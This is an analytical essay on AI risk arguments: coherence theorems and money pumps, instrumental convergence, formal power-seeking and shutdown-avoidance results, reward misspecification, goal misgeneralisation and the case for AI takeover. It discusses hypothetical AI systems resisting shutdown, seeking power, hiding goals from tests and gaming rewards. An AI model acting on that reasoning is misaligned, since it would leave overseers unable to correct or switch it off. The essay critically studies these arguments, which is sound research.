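People regularly break these rules. In a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Within each choice, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical, and independence requires people to ignore this difference.

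The theorem, which nobody disputes, describes only which preferences fit a formula. It is not about intelligence, machines, or losing money. The link to AGI comes from a separate argument about what happens to agents that break the axioms.

### The money pump

A hypothetical agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap that gets it an option it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units of money.

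| Trade | What the agent then has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| Gives up A for C | C | 9 |
| Gives up C for B | B | 8 |
| Gives up B for A | A | 7 |

The agent now has what it began with but is 3 units poorer, even though it wanted every trade. After a second round it has 4 units left, and after a third it has 1. Philosophers call this a money pump.

The coherence argument holds that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to sure losses, that a sufficiently capable AI would not be, and that such an AI would therefore act as an expected-utility maximiser. People who make the argument usually add that the AI would pursue its goal relentlessly and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Thornley traces the argument's use as a prediction about AI to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected-utility maximisation from the mere absence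 of vulnerability to sure losses. Yudkowsky later argued that a family of theorems points to the same conclusion.

Riley Harris, summarising a 2025 paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, breaks the hoped-for prediction into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximisers will do. Bales thinks all three are false. Mathematics can help to settle only the second.

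### Options that an agent leaves unranked

The money pump in the table works only against agents whose preferences run in a circle. To show that an agent must maximise expected utility, one would need a similar argument for each of the four axioms.

Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found none proving that an agent must have consistent preferences to avoid needless losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do involve bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that any policy that doesn't maximise expected utility is worse than some alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it already assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

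An agent can prefer neither of two options without being indifferent between them, so completeness is less obvious than it can seem. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would settle the choice, as it would between two pots of ten dollars each. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, meaning that the person has not ranked the two options.

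No utilities can represent these preferences. The album would need the same utility as the egg alone and the same utility as the egg plus a dollar, but the egg plus a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone.

There is a money pump for such an agent too. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. Somebody offers the album in exchange for both, and since the agent has no preference, it may accept. The same person then offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album. The agent again has no preference, so it may accept and lose a dollar for nothing.

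But its preferences don't require it to make both trades. It could follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley shows that this rule protects against every pump of this kind. He also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if every remaining option were worse than one it had turned down, and an agent with foresight would avoid that situation.

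Yudkowsky replied that he would swap the unranked goods in whichever direction completed the money pump, since an agent with no preference either way had little reason to object. Thornley's rule gives the agent a reason to object even without a preference. Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which also escapes the theorem because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future and avoids such losses without maximising expected utility. Thornley described an arbitrarily powerful agent with the kind of gap discussed above, but Yudkowsky still wanted to know what it would actually do.

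A stronger reply is that an agent with one gap in its preferences hardly differs from an expected-utility maximiser, and that it needs memory, foresight and a special rule to avoid choices that leave it worse off. Thornley accepts this for a single gap, but an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently. How many gaps a real AGI would have depends on how developers train it.

The case for continuity is also weak. Bales points out that the closest thing to a money-pump argument for it involves an agent that will pay a penny to remove any risk of some dreadful outcome, however tiny the risk. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though we may find its behavior odd.

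### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation at all

Even if only expected-utility maximisers were safe from money pumps, an AGI might still be vulnerable to them. The argument that it would be safe is that developers will put enormous effort into making it competent, better systems will drive out worse ones, and AI will help with the work. Bales agrees that all this would make a system less exploitable, but doubts that it would remove every weakness.

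He compares AGI with a company whose three directors decide by majority vote. Suppose one of them ranks the options X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and the last ranks them Z, X, Y. Each director is perfectly consistent. Yet the board prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one and Z to X by two to one, so in principle it is as easy to pump as the agent in the table. Companies face fierce competition and many of them still vote this way. Presumably outsiders rarely manage to exploit it, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk. (Shareholders may also want votes for reasons that have nothing to do with good decisions, which would not carry over to a machine.)

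Researchers have observed that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than people do, which also seems to count against the claim that a capable system must have consistent goals. The reason may be that a more intelligent creature notices more distinctions and forms preferences about them, which gives it more ways to be inconsistent.

Inconsistent preferences do an AGI no damage unless somebody exploits them, and that person would have to know its preferences, have the right goods to trade and want to do it. Most people who take advantage of others use easier methods, such as lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against these. Effort spent making an AGI consistent also can't be spent on, say, teaching it about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly over a detailed picture of the world takes more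 computation than any machine could do, so an AGI could at best approximate it.

Bales ends up with a weaker claim, that development will push AGI towards behaving like an agent that can't be exploited, especially in situations it meets often and where exploitation is a serious danger. That is believable, but AGI could still be quite inconsistent in other situations.

### What the description predicts

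A participant in Yitz's thread asked what we would learn about an AGI's behaviour from knowing that it maximised expected utility. Shah (2018) had already argued, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, that we would learn nothing unless we also knew something about its utilities.

In his one-line proof, he defines a utility function that can be built for any system. It gives 1 point whenever the system does what it would in fact do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 points otherwise. The system therefore gets the maximum score at every step. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximiser, and so is a program that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. The victim of the money pump also qualifies, because it may have wanted to hold A, C, B and A in that order and been willing to pay 3 units to do so.

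The trick is less artificial than it looks. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) points out that an airline has not exploited someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The axioms don't limit what an agent may care about, so it may care about the order in which things happen.

Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot. But that is a fact about the people who build machines, and no theorem about consistent choice implies it. The coherence argument does not show that intelligence alone gives a system goals, in the ordinary sense of aiming at some result.

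Grace accepts the logic but thinks that how likely a behaviour is matters more than whether it is possible, and that coherence changes the likelihoods. An observer can always invent preferences that would make a system's behaviour consistent, but the system may not have those preferences. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership included. The assistant might value that exact sequence of purchases, but more probably it wants its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently each time. In that case it is wasting money by its own standards, so both the assistant and its makers have a reason to correct the fault. A rival assistant without it would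 also have an advantage.

Grace also guesses that if such corrections were made to a creature that will sometimes give ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it would probably settle on giving about twelve. It would be much less likely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. The corrected creature wants much the same things as before and wastes less in getting them, so it is more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

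Grace's is the best reply to Shah.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made people consistent, as the Allais case shows. The pressure may also not apply to a system without anything like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accordingly claims only a non-zero pressure towards coherence in systems that are already at least minimally goal-directed. Shah largely agreed with Grace about systems that already have goals of some kind, but thought the weak step was the earlier one from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

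### Why people may build agents anyway

The missing goals could come from the people who build and buy AI. They want things done, and describing a result is often easier than spelling out the steps. A system that searches for ways to reach a result may also find one that no person would have thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with a famous move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) makes the economic case but denies that intelligence automatically brings agency. He divides agency into six traits: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, judging plans by their outcomes, caring about large and distant effects, working towards a single plan, and adapting it when circumstances change. Each is a matter of degree. A satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic judges outcomes to a limited extent and has little of the other traits.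 Ngo can imagine a language model that has none of the six but answers questions no human can, because he thinks these traits develop only when training selects for them.

Ngo still expects developers to select for them. The broader a system's task, the more useful it is for the system to work out how to do it itself. An AI running a company, for example, would have to choose actions based on their consequences over years. If several training methods could produce AGI, Ngo thinks economic pressure would favour the ones that produce the most agentic systems, at least until alignment problems became serious.

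Companies now sell agents, so part of this forecast has come true. But customers' demand for results does not determine how much of the goal-seeking the AI must do. Shah suggests that a person could decide each morning what an AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Together they would pursue a long-term goal that the AI itself did not have. He doesn't claim that this would be safe, since a very powerful system could do a lot of harm in a day. The arrangement might also lose out commercially if the person became its slowest part.

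### Whether the goals would stay fixed

An agent could have consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent ones on Tuesday. The four axioms do not rule this out, because they concern preferences at one time. A LessWrong writer known as nostalgebraist raised the issue in a 2022 post titled *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* The question is fair, since people's own goals change so much over a lifetime.

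One argument that an agent would protect its goals is that it can lose resources when they change. An agent that pays 1 unit to swap A for B on Monday and 1 unit to swap back on Tuesday has lost 2 units, and if it had foreseen this, it might have tried to prevent the change. Häggström's argument is that an agent would judge any new goal by its present one. Both arguments assume an agent that already looks ahead and judges the future by its current goals, and neither explains why an AGI would be that kind of agent.

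Goals can also shift without any decision to change them. Ngo describes goals as built from an agent's concepts, so they extend to new things as those concepts do. An agent trained in a simulation might apply its attitudes to the corresponding things in the real world, with results that are hard to predict. An assistant that wants whatever its user wants will switch projects when the user does, though its final goal stays the same.

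Even an agent with a definite goal might have a reason to give it up. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AGI might alter its own utility function in order to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. For example, a paperclip maximiser might give in whenever someone threatens its factories. If it made itself value defiance for its own sake, the threats might stop and it could make more paperclips, but only if other agents could at least partly observe its utility function. Miller and colleagues speculate that AGIs in highly competitive surroundings might even converge on nearly the same utility function. Häggström's exception for a machine under threat, described earlier, may therefore be less unusual than it seemed.

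None of this makes an AGI with changeable goals safe. It could drift away from good goals as easily as from bad ones.

### The claim that survives

The coherence argument supports, at most, a conditional claim. If a capable system already pursues certain results across many situations, then its makers, its competitors and perhaps the system itself will tend to make it pursue them more consistently, at least where inconsistency causes significant losses and is easy to correct. Together with commercial demand for agents, this makes it likely that some of the most capable systems people build will be strongly goal-directed. That is a prediction about the systems companies are likely to build, and it depends on evidence about training and markets as well as on mathematics. It leaves open what the goals would be and how long they would last.

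Capable systems need not have consistent goals, but this only weakly supports the claim that AGI will be a mere tool. Shah and Thornley show that such systems are possible by describing ones that lack goals or leave options unranked. Their examples do not show whether companies would choose to build them when customers are paying for agents.

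## Whether agents with different goals would all seek power

Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that we could predict some of the behaviour of strongly goal-directed agents without knowing their final goals, because a few means are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. In his 2014 book he applied the idea to a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, which include human bodies, and to eliminate potential threats, which might include people.

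Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom explicitly used the idea of power much in those papers. Later writers adopted "power" as a general term, since survival, money and knowledge all increase what an agent can do. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), defends the idea that machines would seek power against the objection that evolution made people ambitious and will not do the same for machines. He argues from the usefulness of power rather than from human ambition, and that usefulness would give a machine with no evolutionary past the same reason to want it. He takes more seriously a different version of the objection, that developers may find it fairly easy to train systems not to seek power if they try, an effort that had no counterpart in evolution.

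The claim about power can easily be made true by definition. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful to everyone. But free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, so this kind of usefulness doesn't show that a superintelligence would seek power. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he doubts that the existing accounts support the alarming conclusion. Anyone who wants to prove a theorem about power has to define such terms first.

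### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the first formal theory of when the best course of action involves seeking power, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021). They wanted to find out whether the worry that machines would seek power comes from imagining machines as people or from the situations that machines would be in.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent knows which state it is in and picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent cares about the future. At γ = 0 it cares only about the next state, and as γ approaches 1 it becomes more patient. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every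 state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over a range of reward functions, of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. The factor at the front stops the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

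Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. Money and freedom of movement would count as power under this definition, but it doesn't refer to other people.

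The theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. There are infinitely many of these, so Turner and colleagues compare them in groups. Each group contains all the reward functions made by rearranging one set of rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, in every group, it is the better of two actions for at least as many reward functions as the other is.

Their result about shutdown concerns a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward. They prove that when such an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, it tends not to end up in any particular one. A robot, for example, tends not to idle for ever on one particular spot, though it may pass through it. Shutdown is usually a state that the agent can never leave, so the agent tends to avoid it altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who moves towards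 a ghost and dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of different situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

The best action is not always the one that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

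### A small count

Suppose an agent can either shut down or go on to any of three lasting outcomes, A, B and C. It values shutdown, A, B and C at 8, 5, 2 and 1 in some order, but we don't know the order. Shutdown gets the 8 in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, so a patient agent goes on in those 18. Any four different numbers would give the same result. If we don't know the numbers either, and draw all four independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4.

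The agent continues three times in four because three of the four outcomes lie in that direction. We did not have to assume that it fears death or enjoys control. Turner and colleagues are right that this kind of argument doesn't depend on imagining machines as people.

We can replace the single shutdown outcome with ten harmless ones, in each of which the agent gives up all influence over the outside world and occupies itself with some internal process for ever. The harmless branch then contains 10 of the 13 outcomes, so it is best in about 77 per cent of cases. The agent now usually chooses this branch, which it usually avoided when shutdown was the only outcome there.

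Thorstad uses this idea against the theorem. He imagines replacing shutdown with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

If a defender of the theorem accepts this, developers can remove the threat just by telling their agents about Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value all ways of counting sheep about equally, because they are so similar. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but he points out that the defender would then have to give up the method of counting outcomes that made shutdown look unlikely.

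I think the reply is correct and that Thorstad is right about its drawback, as the small count shows. If the ten harmless outcomes always have the same value, the harmless branch is again best in only 1 case of 4. But if the agent also sees no difference between A, B and C, shutdown is best in 1 case of 2. The answer depends on which outcomes the agent cares to distinguish, which is a fact about its goals.

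The theorem's defender can still say that the goals people worry about concern the outside world. Going on leads to outcomes that differ in that world, whereas the sheep-counting states have no effect on it. That seems plausible to me, but it is an assumption about what an AGI would want, and counting can't establish it.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Thorstad also objects that the theorem gives no reason to think that an agent would try to take control from humanity, which a prediction of catastrophe requires. It does give a reason to think that an agent would avoid being switched off, which helps to answer people who say that we could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take control.

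Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. They present this as an extrapolation and write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

One could try to fill the gap by arguing that an agent keeps its options open best by taking everything it can, so that nobody else can close them off. Thorstad cites Gallow's reply that eliminating or subduing people might close off options too, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Nor does a preference for keeping options open have to be strong enough to outweigh everything else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people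 who live there. (Countries also have rivals that can hit back, which might not be true of a superintelligence.)

Power in this theorem means only an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too, so the theorem is not necessarily about danger.

Thorstad is right about what the theorem leaves out. But avoiding shutdown would matter even in a machine that didn't try to rule anyone. Developers can correct a faulty system more safely if they can turn it off, and a system that prevented this could do a lot of damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

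### What relabelled values tell us about real ones

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearrangements of an agent's rewards are relevant to its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Suppose an agent's values make it choose shutdown. Most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has.

He gives the example of a man who can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values produces a man who prefers robbery. A few people may be like that, but this doesn't mean the first man came close to being one of them. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of the values would favour a crime, yet the first man would be no more likely to commit one.

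This objection is more general than the Dreamland one, because it applies however we describe the outcomes. The vote gives every rearrangement equal weight, even though training does not. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that, under their conditions, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking if we have no prior information. They add that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

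Thorstad goes further and says that a superintelligence would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning and training data were imperfect. That is also a prediction about training, and his analogy does not prove it, because the man in the street had parents, friends and a human brain. An AGI might learn what people consider wrong without coming to care about it, as Dung argued about moral knowledge in general.

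### Two attempts to extend the theorem to trained agents

Turner's original paper cautioned that its theorem did not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, since agents usually cannot observe everything relevant in the real world and the policies they learn are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) made the second point more strongly, stating that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal at collecting reward.

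"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" replaces the assumption that agents act optimally with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing some setting, such as which outcomes get high rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The paper shows that this condition is enough to make a wide range of decision-makers tend to seek power, including ones that learn from experience and are far from perfect.

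Such a tendency may require little intelligence, since an agent that picked one of the four outcomes at random would still keep running three times in four. The extension therefore answers the objection that real agents are not optimal. It does less to answer Thorstad's objection about relabelled values, because it leaves open which settings developers are likely to choose. If they can redirect a training procedure towards almost anything, they may be able to use it to produce agents that accept being switched off.

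In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. They assume that the agent has learned one of the goals in the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards it received in training.

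Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot by rewarding it for moving boxes to the right shelves, and nobody tries to switch it off during training. The robot would earn the same rewards whether it wanted only to get boxes onto the right shelves or also wanted to obey orders to stop, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation it has faced. The training therefore doesn't determine what the robot will do when somebody first tries to switch it off.

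This is the best of the formal arguments for expecting trained agents to avoid shutdown, because it accounts for what developers reward and covers only the goals that training leaves open. But to say which behaviour is likely, we need to know how likely the agent is to learn each of those goals. If learning favours simple goals, or goals like those people express in text, the answer may differ from the one we would get by treating all the goals as equally likely. Developers can also include shutdown in the training, which would rule out some of the goals that favour resisting it.

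### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence with a different model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He thinks it is fair to ask why Sia must have desires at all, and whether training her for a task would make her more likely to want to do it. But he sets these doubts aside to see whether the conclusion would follow even if Bostrom were right on both points.

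Examples show why the thesis is less obvious than it sounds, though they can't refute it. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources and improving her own mind would only delay her. Gallow adds that he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, even though the money might be useful, because he values his time more. One might reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says Sia's costs would be low is already making an assumption about her desires.

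He sets a low standard for convergence. If Sia has n options, an act counts as convergent when she is more likely than 1 in n to choose it, even if she will probably choose something else. By this standard he finds that random desires produce a bias towards three things:

- acts that leave less to chance
- keeping her present desires
- acts that give her more choices later

He does not find a bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. In some cases these may coincide with having more choices later, but they are not the same thing. An agent in Dreamland, for instance, has a great many choices but no influence.

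The biases are often small. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia's random desires are equally likely to favour either. Adding more options can't raise an act's chance of being her favourite, so that chance is never better than even. Suppose one of her three options leads to a certain outcome, and each of the others is an even gamble between two outcomes of its own. Without any bias, she would choose the certain outcome a third of the time. If her desires follow a bell curve, as Gallow assumes for this result, she chooses it about 37 per cent of the time. She chooses each gamble slightly less often because the average of two random values tends to be middling, and middling options are seldom the best.

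The bias towards having more choices later can be larger. In the small count, going on is the better first move in three cases out of four. The size of the bias depends on the decision, and Gallow points out that nobody has a natural way to spread probabilities over all the decisions a superintelligence might face. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

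His finding about desire preservation is also open to dispute. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. Even if they are right, an agent that chooses by its present goals may still usually protect them, because it can have a reason to do something that rationality doesn't strictly require.

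I have another reservation about Gallow's result. He treats Sia's desires about different possible worlds as independent, so we can't infer from how much she wants one world how much she wants another that differs from it by a grain of sand. People's desires are more patterned than that, and a machine's probably would be too. A machine that wanted paperclips, knowledge or happy customers would rate many similar worlds similarly, and extra resources would often help it reach the ones it liked. Gallow may therefore underestimate how far agents with goals an AGI might plausibly have would converge on seeking power. But anyone who makes this reply is assuming something about the AGI's goals, and so is no longer arguing from ignorance of them.

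### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney has given the most careful defence of the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He thinks the idea contains some truth, and his proofs show how much and where its limits are. They cover a wider range of goals than the theorem of Turner and colleagues, because they apply to agents with any ranking of final outcomes, not only to those that add up rewards over time.

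He does assume that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument from sure losses. He also assumes the agent is certain that its utilities will not change. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. Its utilities are random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to get any given value, and no pattern of values is ruled out in advance. He excludes only agents that value every outcome equally, since they would have no goals to pursue.

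Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. In his simplest sense, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position, because the extra lottery is the best one for some goals and the agent can ignore it otherwise.

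He also considers positions that widen the agent's range of available lotteries in every direction, so whatever lottery it would have chosen before, it can now move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent will choose the more powerful position with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

Survival fits this account fairly well. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so only one lottery is open to it. If it could have got the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money fits to the extent that it helps with any goal.

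In practice, though, most choices open some possibilities and close others. Someone who spends years running for office gives up a quiet life. Tarsney extends his results to some of these cases by comparing the sizes of two ranges of lotteries, even when they contain different outcomes. But he also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. For example, with four possible outcomes, an agent can either eliminate one, leaving the other three equally likely, or favour one, giving it a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The table shows the best expected utility that two agents could get from each kind of power.

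| Agent | Eliminating one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. We can't say which of these kinds of power a random agent would choose until we know which sort of agent is more common. This limits predictions about power-seeking even for perfectly rational agents.

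The difficulty is smaller when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could be certain of getting the outcome it wanted, so no position could be better for achieving its goals, whatever they were. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, unless the drawbacks were very large or the agent already expected to do very well without it.

The prediction that agents with different goals would all seek power is most reliable for a superintelligence that could outmatch everyone else. It may be little help in predicting what AI agents will do if they live among many others of comparable strength, as powerful people do now. Whether one system will get so far ahead depends on the technology and on how many rivals it has, so anyone who doubts that this could happen has a reason to doubt the prediction too.

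Tarsney does not calculate how likely an agent would be to seek power when success is doubtful and failure would leave it much worse off, though he thinks this would be the most interesting thing to know. He also leaves open whether an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, but if we know nothing about its preferences, we have no more reason to expect this than to expect it to enjoy power.

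He also does not show that one agent's power must come at the expense of another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. That may well describe people and a misaligned AGI, but it again depends on the AGI's goals.

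### The version with a proof

The proofs apply to most possible goals. If an agent maximises expected utility, and its goals are equally likely to favour any outcome, it is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything the alternative does and more. In the finite worlds that Turner and colleagues study, perfectly patient agents also tend to avoid a permanent shutdown state when they could end up in several other states instead. Krakovna and Kramar extend the shutdown result, under further simplifying assumptions, to agents that learn some goal consistent with their training rewards.

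Nobody has proved that the AGIs companies are likely to build would try to take power from humanity. A proof would require knowing what goals training produces, how much power would be worth having given those goals, and what opportunities the system would have to take it. We would need the same missing information to show that an AGI would let us switch it off. Thorstad and Gallow find gaps in the arguments for danger, but they do not show that training will produce an agent that accepts shutdown.

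## Whether training would give an AGI goals nobody intended

An AI system's behaviour comes from training, so any goals it has must come from training too. Training can seem to go well and still give the system a goal its developers didn't intend.

### How a reward can teach the wrong goal

Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing, which researchers call reward mis-specification. Thorstad recounts a 2017 example from Leike and colleagues, in which an agent in a simple simulation was supposed to water tomatoes. Its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.

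In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the training conditions. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent that learned to open chests. Each chest required a key, so the agent came to pursue keys as well as chests. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys instead of opening chests.

These faults need different remedies. The key collector loses reward when it ignores chests, so more training in the new surroundings would probably correct it. More training on the tomato reward would only make the other agent better at keeping the bucket on. In either case the developers have to notice the fault first, which would be harder with a system that understood enough to hide its goals.

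Nobody disputes that training can give small agents in toy worlds unintended goals, but people disagree about whether it would do the same to an AGI, and whether the AGI's goals would be wrong enough to cause a disaster.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known case for expecting disaster is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile reply, criticizes the book for relying on an extended metaphor and never setting out its premises clearly. Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). Premises 3 to 5 below follow his version, and premises 1 and 2 support premise 3.

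1. Developers select an AI's behaviour but do not directly choose the drives that produce it.
2. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people ended up wanting other things, and many now use birth control.
3. AIs built with anything like current techniques will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
4. The world that such an AI would want most is one that people would consider almost worthless.
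5. A superintelligence with such drives could take over the world and turn it into what it wants most.

The conclusion is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with such techniques, it will take over and leave almost nothing that people value.

Premise 1 is an observation about how developers build AI. Premise 2 states facts about people, which are evidence about machines only by analogy. The other three premises are extrapolations. Premise 3 extends what we know about training and evolution to systems that don't exist yet, and premises 4 and 5 are about what a superintelligence would want and could do, which we can't observe directly in any present system.

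The critics also say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. That seems too harsh about premise 3, since if it is true, strange drives should sometimes show up in the systems we already have. But as Carlsmith points out, anyone who uses such evidence has to count the evidence against the premise as well as the evidence for it. People often cite Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a sign that alignment is hard. They should also take into account how few chatbots have behaved like that since.

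### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Birth control let people get what they wanted without the reproduction that evolution had selected for. An AI might likewise meet options that did not exist in training. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which replies to the book and treats an AI takeover as plausible but far from certain, argues that most people still want children. Many also want the children to be their own, and would not go to a sperm bank for a genetically superior father. On this view, evolution's results have carried over to modern life better than the analogy suggests. Still, people in many rich countries average fewer than two children, and an AI that kept only that closely to its training would be worrying.

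Carlsmith raises a more important difference. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are from a vast amount of human writing before developers start rewarding it for being honest and helpful, so its motives can form around those concepts. Developers can also test a system in unfamiliar situations and retrain it if it behaves badly, although a system that was hiding its goals could pass those tests.

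Evolution is one real case in which selecting for behaviour produced minds that want something other than what was selected for. This makes premise 3 believable but not nearly certain, because AI training differs from evolution in ways that affect which goals a system would learn.

### Counting the goals that fit

According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on the argument that most of the goals an AI might end up pursuing are incompatible with our survival. This is a counting argument, like the one about shutdown, but it counts the goals a system might learn in training.

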